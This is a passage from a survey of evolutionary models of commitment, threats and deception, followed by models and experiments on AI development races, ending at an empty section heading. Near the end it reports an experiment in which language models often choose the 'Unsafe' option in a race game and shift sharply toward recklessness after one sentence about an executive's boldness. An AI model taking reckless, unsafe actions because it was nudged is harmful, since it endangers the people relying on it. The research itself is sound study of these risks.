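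The theorem holds for any finite number of players, but only under several conditions. Actions must vary continuously, like output or effort, and payoffs must change smoothly with them. Players must be at an equilibrium where each could do a little more or a little less. Types with higher payoffs must grow faster, and players must be able to see each other's preferences. The proof doesn't cover contests with a few distinct actions, such as attacking or yielding, which need an analysis like Banerjee and Weibull's. It also doesn't cover many repeated games, which have so many equilibria that nobody can say which one a small bias would lead to.

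The "almost every" theorem also leaves open which endpoint selection reaches, since it only rules one out. The guaranteed departure from that endpoint could be kindness, spite or a tendency to underestimate oneself. To conclude that selection favours threats or recklessness in particular, one must also know that the rival will back off and that his backing off helps.

Heifetz and colleagues offer their model of bias as an evolutionary explanation for overconfidence, which psychologists have found in negotiators, managers and entrepreneurs. The explanation fits these groups fairly well, since they have rivals who might retreat. But the same literature also reports overconfidence in physicians and engineers. A doctor who is too sure of a diagnosis has no rival to deter, so at least some overconfidence must have another source.

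Visibility is the most important condition for threats, as it was for a bad temper. If the buyer could not tell that a seller was tough, the seller's toughness would only lose sales.

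## 2001 and after: visible, hidden and faked commitment

The models that followed Güth and Yaari mostly assumed that each player can see what the other wants. Two 2001 papers dropped that assumption, and unusual preferences lost most of their advantage. Ely and Yilankaya (2001), in *Nash equilibrium and the evolution of preferences*, found that when selection acts on the fitness of people's actions, the population as a whole must end up playing a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are fitness. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, found that when preferences are hidden, caring only about one's own material payoff is stable in essentially any standard setting.

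### Fighters nobody can recognise

If committed types look like everyone else in the hawk-dove contest with a prize of 4 and a loss of 10 from injury, a flexible type knows how often opponents attack on average, but not whether its current opponent will. Attacking earns more than yielding when the average attack rate is below 40 per cent and less when it is above, so flexible types adjust their own behaviour until the rate is 40 per cent.

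| Committed types | Flexible types attack | All choices to attack | Committed type earns | Flexible type earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 14% | 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Each committed fighter that joins the population makes the flexible types slightly more cautious, so fights still make up 16 per cent of meetings, as they did among Hawks and Doves. A committed type that opponents could recognise earned 4 in nearly every contest while it was rare, but a hidden one earns 1.2, like everyone else. Selection acts against hidden fighters only when they exceed 40 per cent of the population. Below that, their numbers can drift by chance.

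In other games, a hidden commitment only lowers the player's payoff. The firm that overvalued its output by 2.4 earned 17.92 because its unbiased rival saw the bias and cut back to 3.2 units. A rival that cannot see the bias keeps making 4 units. The biased firm then makes 5.2 units and earns 14.56, less than the 16 it would earn without the bias.

Ely and Yilankaya add that, under weak further assumptions, the population must play a perfect equilibrium, which means roughly that each choice must still be a good one if others occasionally make mistakes. This makes hidden threats harder to sustain. A responder in the ultimatum game who rejects anything below £4 loses nothing as long as every proposer offers £4. But if proposers occasionally offer £1 by mistake, the responder turns down money that a less demanding one would take, and selection slowly works against her.

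Ok and Vega-Redondo's result holds only if society is divided into many groups, presumably because with only a few, hurting a rival can again improve one's rank, as in Schaffer's small populations. Heller and Mohlin mention a 2013 model by Gamba in which unusual preferences survive even though nobody can see them, because people's beliefs only have to fit what they have experienced, and a rival who always gives way, for instance, never finds out whether the threat was real.

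The results also change if people tend to meet others of their own type. Alger and Weibull (2013) showed in *Homo Moralis* that hidden preferences then evolve towards a mixture of selfishness and morality, with morality meaning doing what would be best if everybody did the same. The weight on morality equals the degree to which people meet their own type. If a rare type meets itself half the time, as might happen among siblings, people with the stable preferences attack in only about 13 per cent of these contests, and each earns 1.91 on average instead of 1.2.

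### A partly visible commitment

People can usually read each other a little. Suppose opponents recognise a committed type with probability *s* and yield to it, and otherwise notice nothing. The first committed type to appear earns 4*s* + 1.2(1 − *s*). This is more than 1.2 for any *s* above zero, because a fighter breaks even when unrecognised. The rejecter in the ultimatum game lost money on each unrecognised rejection, so she needed proposers to recognise her more than one time in four.

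As committed types spread, they meet each other more often. If their share is *p*, flexible types earn 1.2(1 − *ps*), because they get nothing from the opponents they recognise and 1.2 on average from the rest. Setting this equal to what committed types earn gives the stable share:

*p* = 2.8/(10 − 4.2*s*)

| Chance of recognition | Committed types | Meetings that are fights | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
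| None | anything up to 40% | 16% | 1.2 |
| 25% | 31% | 18% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 35% | 20% | 0.99 |
| 75% | 41% | 23% | 0.83 |
| 100% | 48% | 28% | 0.62 |

So if committed and flexible types are the only ones around, everyone is worse off when commitment is easier to see.

The table also assumes that nobody fakes the sign. A bluffer could show it, take the prize from anyone who yields, and back away from real fighters. In the bottom row, the first bluffer would earn about 2.07, more than three times what everyone else earns. But bluffing makes the sign less reliable. Anyone who attacks a sign-bearer gains 4 if the bearer is a bluffer and loses 3 on average if the bearer is a real fighter, so attacking is worthwhile once more than three in seven signs are fake.

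### The secret handshake

Visible differences can help peaceful types too. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), Arthur Robson explained how, using a coordination game, in which two players gain by doing the same thing. For example, each might earn 1 if both use an old method, 2 if both use a new one, and nothing if they differ. If everyone else uses the old method, a lone user of the new one earns nothing.

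Robson's mutant carries a signal he called a secret handshake, which does not reduce its payoff. It uses the new method with anyone who returns the signal and the old method with everyone else. When mutants are 5 per cent of the population, their average payoff is 1.05, compared with 1 for the others, and the gap widens as they spread.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the improvement is only temporary. Two players who use the handshake can cooperate, but each would gain by cheating, so a later mutant can give the handshake and then cheat. Peace in the hawk-dove game is vulnerable in the same way, since an impostor who attacks a trusting partner gets 4 instead of 2.

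Visible preferences work like a handshake that nobody can fake. In 2007 Eddie Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya built a model in which evolution could choose among all possible preferences over the outcomes of a game, and players saw each other's preferences with a fixed probability. If they always see them, only efficient outcomes can be stable. Efficient here means that no other strategy would give the players more if both of them used it. When everyone attacks with probability *q* in the hawk-dove contest, each earns

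2 − 5*q*²

This is highest when *q* is zero, so the efficient outcome is to share.

The population with 48 per cent committed fighters is therefore unstable once other preferences can arise. A newcomer that is indifferent between all outcomes is willing to take any action, so it can attack every incumbent, as a committed type would, but share with other newcomers. The incumbents can see that it is different, but they care only about what happens in the contest, not whom they face, so their best replies stay the same and flexible types yield to it. The newcomer earns 0.62 on average against the incumbents, the same as they earn against each other, and 2 against its own kind. Such a newcomer can invade any population whose members treat each other inefficiently. The earlier models left it out because they allowed only a few preferences.

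If players nearly always see each other's preferences, stable outcomes must still be efficient, and if they almost never do, behaviour must still look self-interested. In between, which outcomes are stable depends on the game. Dekel and his colleagues also found that some strict equilibria, in which either player would lose by changing his choice, stop being stable if players have even a very small chance of seeing the opponent's preferences in full. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that this depends on how much each look reveals. If it reveals almost nothing, every strict equilibrium remains stable, no matter how often players get one.

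### Types that single out strangers

The newcomer in the last argument succeeds because the incumbents recognize it but do nothing to stop it. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, kept almost the same model but let preferences also depend on the opponent's preferences. Their key type, which they call discriminating, follows some custom with its own kind and lowers the payoff of everyone else as much as it can.

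Discriminating types can sustain almost any custom. In the hawk-dove contest, they attack every outsider, who can do no better than yield and get nothing. Herold and Kuzmics prove that if players see each other's types well enough, any custom that gives members more than an outsider can guarantee itself is stable. Members who attack each other with probability *q* earn 2 − 5*q*² each, which is above zero for any *q* up to about 63 per cent. A population that shares peacefully and earns 2 each can therefore be stable, but so can one whose members attack each other 60 per cent of the time and earn 0.2 each, far less than in the ordinary hawk-dove mix.

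The peaceful custom is easier to defend than the violent one. An outsider who attacks peaceful members gets 4 when they mistake it for one of their own and −3 when they recognise it. An outsider that can't predict which will happen averages less than the members' 2 if they recognise it more than 29 per cent of the time. In the violent population, an outsider does best to yield, which earns it 0.8 when the members fail to recognise it. It averages less than their 0.2 only if they recognise it more than 75 per cent of the time. The members only need to know that it is an outsider, not what kind.

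Herold and Kuzmics also argue that types which treat everyone alike rarely last. In a peaceful population of such types, some members might tend to yield to a type that doesn't exist yet. This tendency does them no harm, so it can spread by chance, much as Mice did among Retaliators. If the favoured type then appears, it can take whatever it likes from them.

According to these results, visible preferences guarantee neither peace nor violence, and Herold and Kuzmics concede that the method has almost no power to predict outcomes when preferences are visible. It does predict that the stable aggressor will treat strangers worst, whereas the committed type in the earlier models fights its own kind as readily as anyone else. Herold and Kuzmics observe that hostility towards people who seem different is "an unfortunate, yet common, human trait".

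### When deception can evolve

All of these models fix in advance how well players can see each other. Robson and Larry Samuelson objected in 2011 that signals such as a tightening of the lips or a flash of the eyes also evolve, and that theorists can't just assume mimicry away. They wanted a single model of how preferences, signals about them, and reactions to those signals evolve.

In Heller and Mohlin's model, an individual inherits both its preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels subtract more from its fitness. When two players differ in level, the cleverer one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences perfectly and can make the victim believe anything about what it will do. It would tell a flexible opponent that it was about to attack, so that the opponent yields. It would tell a Retaliator that it was about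 to share, and then attack. If the deception fails, or if the players are equally clever, each sees the other's preferences.

Heller and Mohlin find that, in all but exceptional games, a population is stable only if everyone behaves efficiently and has the lowest level of sophistication. Clever liars can appear in these games, but no stable population contains them, even though one might expect an arms race between ever better liars and lie detectors. Rock-paper-scissors is an exception, a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Clever and simple players can coexist in it because the burden of being clever cancels out the extra winnings.

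Whether an efficient outcome is stable depends on a player's gain from deviating while the other player does not, and on the effective cost of deception. This is the cost of extra sophistication divided by the chance that it fools the simplest opponents. In games where players can punish a deviation, the efficient outcome is stable when the gain is smaller than the effective cost of deception.

We can apply this to threats by assuming that an attack on a yielding opponent slightly damages the prize, so the attacker gets 3.5 instead of 4. Sharing is then the only efficient outcome, and a player who attacks an opponent who expects to share gains 1.5. Extra sophistication lowers a player's payoff by 0.6.

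| Chance of fooling a simple opponent | Effective cost of deception | Deceiver earns at most | Sharing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0 | 1.85 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.2 | 2.15 | No |

Everyone else earns 2. In the second case sharing breaks down, but no other outcome is stable, so the population never settles.

The result relies on equally sophisticated players seeing each other's preferences completely. Otherwise, two newcomers could not recognise each other and cooperate, and the handshake argument would fail. Heller and Mohlin stress that the outcome depends heavily on what players see when nobody is deceiving anyone. They also treat lying and detecting lies as a single skill, so their model cannot describe a population of good liars who are easily fooled.

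### Opponents too simple to respond

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, brought into the theory opponents who don't react to threats, so that threatening them is useless. Some agents in the model work out a best reply to whomever they face, given how much they care about the other's payoff. Others always take the same action. Fixing an action is a commitment in Schelling's sense, and it requires no preferences.

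Their main example has the same form as the two firms whose price is 12 minus total output. When firms could differ only in spite, the stable type made 4.5 units and earned 13.5. If one firm instead fixes its output and its spiteful rival adjusts, the first firm does best by making 4.5 units. It then earns 13.5, the same as everyone else, so the spiteful firms cannot keep it out.

If working out a best reply costs anything, firms with fixed output do better than flexible ones and displace them. But making more than is profitable to push a rival back works only if the rival reacts, so the advantage of commitment disappears once most firms' outputs are fixed. A firm facing a fixed 4.5, for instance, would do better to make 3.75. Output settles at 4, the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and DiGiovanni and his colleagues show that this is then the only evolutionarily stable strategy.

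That holds for agents who play a single game all their lives. An agent that faces many games needs a separate fixed action for each, but it can apply the same attitude towards other people in all of them. When DiGiovanni and colleagues penalised agents enough for every game-specific rule they carried, their simulated populations returned to calculating types with altruistic or spiteful preferences. The size of the penalty needed, and how much altruism or spite evolved, depended on the mix of games.

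Penalties for complexity also hinder the secret handshake, because a mutant that treats its own kind differently from everyone else is more complicated than an agent with one fixed action. In the coordination example, if the handshake lowers a mutant's payoff by 0.1, mutants earn less than the others until they make up more than a tenth of the population. A small group of mutants would die out before reaching that level, so an inefficient custom can still survive.

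### Opponents who can leave

In Wang and Wu's 2026 model, players choose their partners, whereas in the models described so far they had to deal with whomever they met. They keep changing partners until no two players would both prefer each other to their current partners. Partners can also toss a coin or take turns to decide who gets the better role, as long as neither would gain by ignoring the result.

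One of their examples mixes ordinary selfish players with a stubborn type that takes the same action whatever its partner does. A selfish player has to give way to a stubborn partner and earns 2, but two selfish players can take turns giving way and average 3 each. Selfish players therefore leave their stubborn partners for one another, and the stubborn types end up together, each insisting on the same thing.

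In the hawk-dove contest, a rare committed type earns 4 when pairing is random. But a flexible type gets nothing from a committed partner, while two flexible types who toss a coin for the prize average 2 each. The loser of the toss has no reason to fight because he expects the winner to attack. Once the flexible types have paired off, committed types have only each other as partners and lose 3 per contest on average.

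Wang and Wu prove more generally that if a pair can reach the highest possible joint payoff through an agreement that both would keep out of self-interest, then selfish players do at least as well as any other type, whatever the share of each in the population. The coin toss is such an agreement, so no threat-making disposition can outdo self-interest in the hawk-dove contest when people can see each other's types and change partners freely.

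Selfishness does less well where no agreement of that kind exists. In another of their examples, two selfish players earn 3 each, although they could earn 10 together, with 8 for one and 2 for the other. Players who care only about the joint total reach 10, but some of them receive only 2. Wang and Wu identify two types that avoid both problems. One seeks first the highest joint payoff, then as much of it as possible for itself. The other, which they call parochial, cares only about interactions with its own type and maximises the joint payoff there.

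When people cannot see each other's types, the parochial type keeps its advantage, but the other type can lose its own. A player who leaves a bad match risks getting a new partner who may not be the type they appear to be. A parochial player gets no satisfaction from outsiders, so it loses nothing by taking that risk. Like Herold and Kuzmics' discriminating types, the parochial type treats its own kind differently, but it protects itself by avoiding outsiders rather than attacking them.

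Players in this model lose nothing by changing partners and cannot force a partner to stay. Those assumptions fit business partners better than countries that share a border or animals that share a territory. A disposition to make threats is most likely to succeed between parties who are stuck with each other, and even then only if the rival can see it, bluffers find it hard to copy, and the rival does better by yielding than by standing firm.

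## 2016 to 2026: models and experiments on AI races

Companies that build AI cannot choose their rivals, and each has some idea of how fast the others are moving. In the main models of AI races, cautious developers tend to respond to a reckless rival by speeding up and cutting corners themselves. Recklessness would be an advantage if it made them drop back instead, as a Dove does when it meets a Hawk.

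### Skill minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model that later researchers still use as a reference point. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works. If the system fails, it causes a disaster, and everyone's payoff is 0.

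A working system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams do not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, an average loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

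*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this exceeds 1, the teams are completely safe. When *μ* is close to zero, skill hardly matters and the teams take no precautions.

Knowledge of skill makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own skill cuts more corners the weaker it is. If everyone's skill is public, the leader cuts corners when the second team is close behind. This table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *μ* = 2 and an enmity of 1.

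| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the two-team risks to 0, 19 and 23 per cent. Adding teams raises the risk except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, for instance, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

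The teams in this model all want the same things and differ only in skill. None has a taste for risk, so we can infer little about the preferences of the people in a race from the fact that it is very dangerous.

### When unsafe developers spread

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked whether safe or unsafe developers become more common. In their basic model, developers race in pairs. A safe developer follows every precaution. An unsafe one ignores them and works 1.5 times as fast, but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

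In a short race, the final prize matters far more than income along the way. The table gives the approximate payoff to each row's developer, first in general and then for a setback risk of 60 per cent, where 1 is the value of half the prize won at safe speed. Unsafe developers' winnings count 1.5 times as much because they arrive sooner.

| | Safe rival | Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0 |
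| **Unsafe** | 3(1 − *p*) = 1.2 | 1.5(1 − *p*) = 0.6 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when *p* is above about 33 per cent. But in a simulated population of 100, each developer chooses separately. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more, and occasionally one tries something else at random. Safe behaviour then prevails only when *p* is above about 78 per cent. If unsafe developers are *s* times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).

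| Chance of a setback | Better for developers as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues call these the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones. Near the top of the dilemma zone, unsafe behaviour spreads even though a lone unsafe developer earns less than its safe rivals. At a setback risk of 70 per cent, it earns 0.9 and they earn 1, whereas a lone safe developer earns nothing and its unsafe rivals earn 0.45. Because the lone unsafe developer's disadvantage is much smaller, unsafe behaviour can more easily reach a majority by chance, and the population spends most of its time unsafe.

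A rule against unsafe work would help developers in the dilemma zone and hurt them in the innovation zone. If the setback risk is only 10 per cent, two unsafe developers earn 1.35 each, and forcing both to be safe would cut that to 1. This argument against regulation is narrow because it counts only the developers' earnings as welfare. Han and colleagues also modelled setbacks that hurt the other racers and found the same zones in short races, but a disaster that harmed the public could make restrictions worthwhile at a much lower risk.

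The model also includes a conditional developer, which starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. In a short race it does no better than a safe developer, because it is already behind when it reacts. In a long race, where income during the race matters more than the prize at the end, safe and conditional developers do well. The dilemma can then reverse, and caution spreads in some low-risk races even though developers would earn more by taking risks.

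The dilemma zone grows when there are more than two teams. In short races the compliance zone disappears, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

### Promises with penalties

Regulators rarely know in advance which zone a new technology belongs to. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore models developers who can choose whether to sign a safety agreement. If a developer signs and then cuts corners, the other party can slow it down, but doing so also slows the other party. Nobody can punish a developer that refused to sign.

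This version has five types of developer. One signs and keeps its word, one signs and cheats, one refuses to sign but works safely, and one refuses and works unsafely. The fifth is a punisher, which signs, keeps its word and slows down developers that cheat, but works unsafely against any that refuse to sign.

Unsafe refusers become dominant when the setback risk is low, punishers when it is intermediate, and safe refusers when it is high. Each outcome is the best one for developers at that level of risk, and nobody has to know the risk beforehand. By contrast, when developers punish all unsafe work, effective penalties that burden the punisher little suppress it even in the low-risk innovation zone, where unsafe work serves developers best.

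The payoffs above show why punishers spread. At a setback risk of 60 per cent, two punishers both act safely and earn 1 each, ignoring the small cost of making the agreement. An unsafe refuser who meets a punisher earns only 0.6, because the punisher then acts unsafely too. At a risk of 10 per cent, two refusers earn 1.35 each and have no reason to sign an agreement.

So selection can favour a type that makes threats, and here the threats make the race safer. A punisher resembles the type in the hawk-dove contest that attacks everyone except its own kind. It must be able to see what its rival is doing and slow that rival down. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. An outside institution can do the punishing instead, with similar results.

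### One threshold for everyone

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, modelled a catastrophe that strikes every competitor, no matter who causes it. One of his examples is the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any such chance, but later settled on a maximum acceptable risk of about three in a million.

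Each developer in the model decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but the catastrophe happens if any developer passes some unknown threshold, so the risk depends only on the loosest developer. If there is no catastrophe, the *N* developers compete for a prize, and a developer with looseness *x* wins with probability *x*^*α* divided by the sum of this quantity over all developers. The exponent *α* measures how decisive an advantage is. With *α* = 3, a developer half as loose as its only rival wins one time in nine.

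A developer that is stricter than its rival is no safer for it, because the rival's looser restrictions already determine the risk. It does better by loosening its own restrictions to match. In any equilibrium without randomisation, all developers therefore choose the same level of restriction, even if some of them care much less about the prize.

The developer that wants the prize most sets that level, since it has the strongest reason to go further. Let the catastrophe cost each developer 1 and let *π* be the value of the prize to the keenest one. If the risk *p* rises in proportion to looseness, the safest equilibrium in Polborn's example satisfies

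*p*/(1 − *p*) = *απ*(*N* − 1)/(*N*(*N* + *π*))

Suppose two developers both value the prize at 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the harm the catastrophe would do them. With *α* = 3, the risk is 6.7 per cent. If one of them values the prize at 0.5, the risk rises to 23 per cent for both. If both value it at 0.1 but *α* is 30, so that a small lead is nearly decisive, the risk is 42 per cent. These figures are for the best case. Everyone abandoning restraint completely is always an equilibrium too, because nobody can reduce the risk alone.

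The reckless developer has no advantage over a cautious one that matches it, because they take the same action, win equally often and die together. Selection based on who wins would therefore not make the reckless type more common, though it would remove a developer that refused to match. In Chicken, a driver who throws away his steering wheel makes the other driver swerve, whereas the reckless developer in this race would make its rival take the same risk.

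*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether a player holds back, because a harm that a rival would cause anyway counts equally against racing and waiting. In Polborn's model, the size still matters to a developer at the front, because its next step would add to the danger. Private liability changes the comparison in the 2025 model by imposing a separate loss on the developer responsible. The model predicts that well-designed liability would deter unsafe deployment even when the possible harm includes extinction.

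### Two rivals or many

Polborn also found that the risk of catastrophe is highest with two developers, as long as the prize is no larger than the loss from a catastrophe. With a prize of 0.1 and *α* = 3, the risk falls from 6.7 per cent with two developers to 4.5 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues had found that extra teams usually raise the risk.

The models differ on whose failure can cause a disaster. In the 2013 model, only the winner's can. With five teams, each wins one time in five, so a team's own carelessness usually doesn't matter. When teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, a small cut in safety still improves a team's chance of winning by as much as it would against one rival. Adding teams therefore leaves the benefit of a small cut unchanged but makes it seem less likely that the cut will cause a disaster.

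In Polborn's model, any developer can kill everyone, including itself, whether or not it would have won. Extra competitors hardly reduce the expected harm to a developer from being slightly looser on safety, but they do reduce the benefit, because a slightly stronger product is less likely to beat four rivals than one. When all *N* developers are equally loose, the benefit of being slightly looser is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two developers and 0.16 for five.

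His result would reverse, with more rivals leading to more recklessness, if only the winner's looseness could cause the catastrophe. Going from two developers to five would still reduce each developer's gain from extra looseness by 36 per cent, but it would reduce each one's chance of being the one that causes the catastrophe by 60 per cent.

A year later, Polborn and two colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

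In a large enough market, firms keep racing even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they also make it more dangerous depends on the size of the market.

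The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless one also knows who can cause a catastrophe and what safety uses up. The models' results on commitment are clearer. According to the University of Chicago article, if a firm convincingly commits to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Speed is then a strategic complement, like the two shops' price cuts, and the useful commitment is to caution. A cautious firm could still fall behind its rivals if selection acts on relative payoff, since they share the benefit.

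### People in a paired race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reported how people behave in such a race. The main analysis covers 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half.

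Unsafe also earned more in every round, whatever the other player chose. If the other player chose Safe, Unsafe earned 2.4 and Safe earned 1; if the other player chose Unsafe, the payoffs were 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

The winner of a race risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. At a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who always chose Unsafe had a 60 per cent chance of losing everything, while one who chose it in one round out of nine had a chance of about 7 per cent. Losers kept what they had earned during the race.

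Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected people's attitude to risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe. They measured that attitude by first having each person pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70 units.

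Neither prediction held. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time at the 60 per cent maximum and 56.4 per cent at the 90 per cent maximum. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing that behaviour did not match their model. Unsafe choices were more common in this version, at 64 per cent. But its participants played at a different time, and 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two groups. The difference in unsafe choices was no longer statistically clear once the analysis adjusted for who took part.

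The researchers found predictors of unsafe play only in exploratory analysis, which they had not planned in advance. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

Even this pattern depends on the method of analysis. Some pairs play Unsafe more than others throughout, which can make two players seem to be reacting to each other even when they are not. In the preregistered form of analysis, which allows for such differences, the link with the rival's last move was about half as strong and fell just short of statistical significance.

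The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both sides had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were behind were estimated to be less likely to choose it again.

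Still, the experiment separates risky behaviour from a taste for risk. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) calculated from the same data that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This is to be expected, since Unsafe moves a player forward faster. Promoting the winners would have selected people who had played riskily, but probably not people who liked gambling.

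### When staying behind is safer

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated how four strategies would spread if players copied successful ones. One strategy always plays Safe, and another always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, but one opens with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

When selection is strong, Always Unsafe is the most common type at a maximum risk of 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, the most common type opens with Unsafe and then copies its opponent. Behaviour changes very little, because players of this type choose Unsafe in every round against each other and against Always Unsafe players. At 90 per cent, the type that opens with Safe becomes the most common, and unsafe play almost disappears.

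In a nine-round race against an Always Unsafe rival, for example, a player who opens with Safe falls half a step behind and stays there. This player never wins, so it never risks a setback, and it earns 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6. The rival wins and has 118.4 before any setback. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the rival keeps this one time in ten, for an average of about 11.8. At 60 per cent, it would average about 47.

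A player who opens with Safe gives up the prize to a dangerous rival, as a Dove does. Here only the rival then bears the risk, whereas in Polborn's race the loser would bear it too. The simulated Always Safe type does badly at every risk level tested, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, win by half a step and run very little risk.

The model explains the participants' behaviour less well. It predicts a collapse in unsafe play between 60 and 90 per cent, which did not happen. To fit the data, the researchers had to make selection very weak and random changes of strategy frequent. With that much noise, the model can match the average amount of unsafe play but does little to explain why people chose it.

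### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues ran the race with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each playing against itself. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 per cent of the time, closest to the human figure of 56 per cent. Google's three Gemini models chose Unsafe most often, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reaching 83 per cent.

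The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. This table shows the share of Unsafe choices for five of them, for the simulated population under strong selection, and for people. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
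| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, the rival's last move best predicted the next choice.

Pham and colleagues sorted each player's first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Selection needs variation, and there may be very little among copies of a single model, but there is a good deal in a market with several different models.

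A model's apparent attitude to risk was also easy to change. The researchers told some models that the company's executive had one of six attitudes, from very cautious to very bold. Changing the attitude from most cautious to boldest raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' own attitudes, measured before the game, had made almost no difference. One sentence from a developer or customer could therefore make a model compete recklessly, without any selection.

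Races with three, four and five players did not settle the dispute about how the number of players affects risk-taking. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 per cent of its moves respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 per cent. The payoffs and instructions also changed with the number of players, so even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret.

It is also unclear how much such choices reflect an understanding of the game. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the seven, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time. But it correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. Its play also changed when neutral letters replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", and the change depended on which letter stood for which action. More capable models may follow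 the race much better, but the researchers did not run the same test on the seven. Some of their caution could be a reaction to the word "unsafe" rather than to the chance of losing the prize.

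## 2019 to 2026: arguments about selection among AI systems

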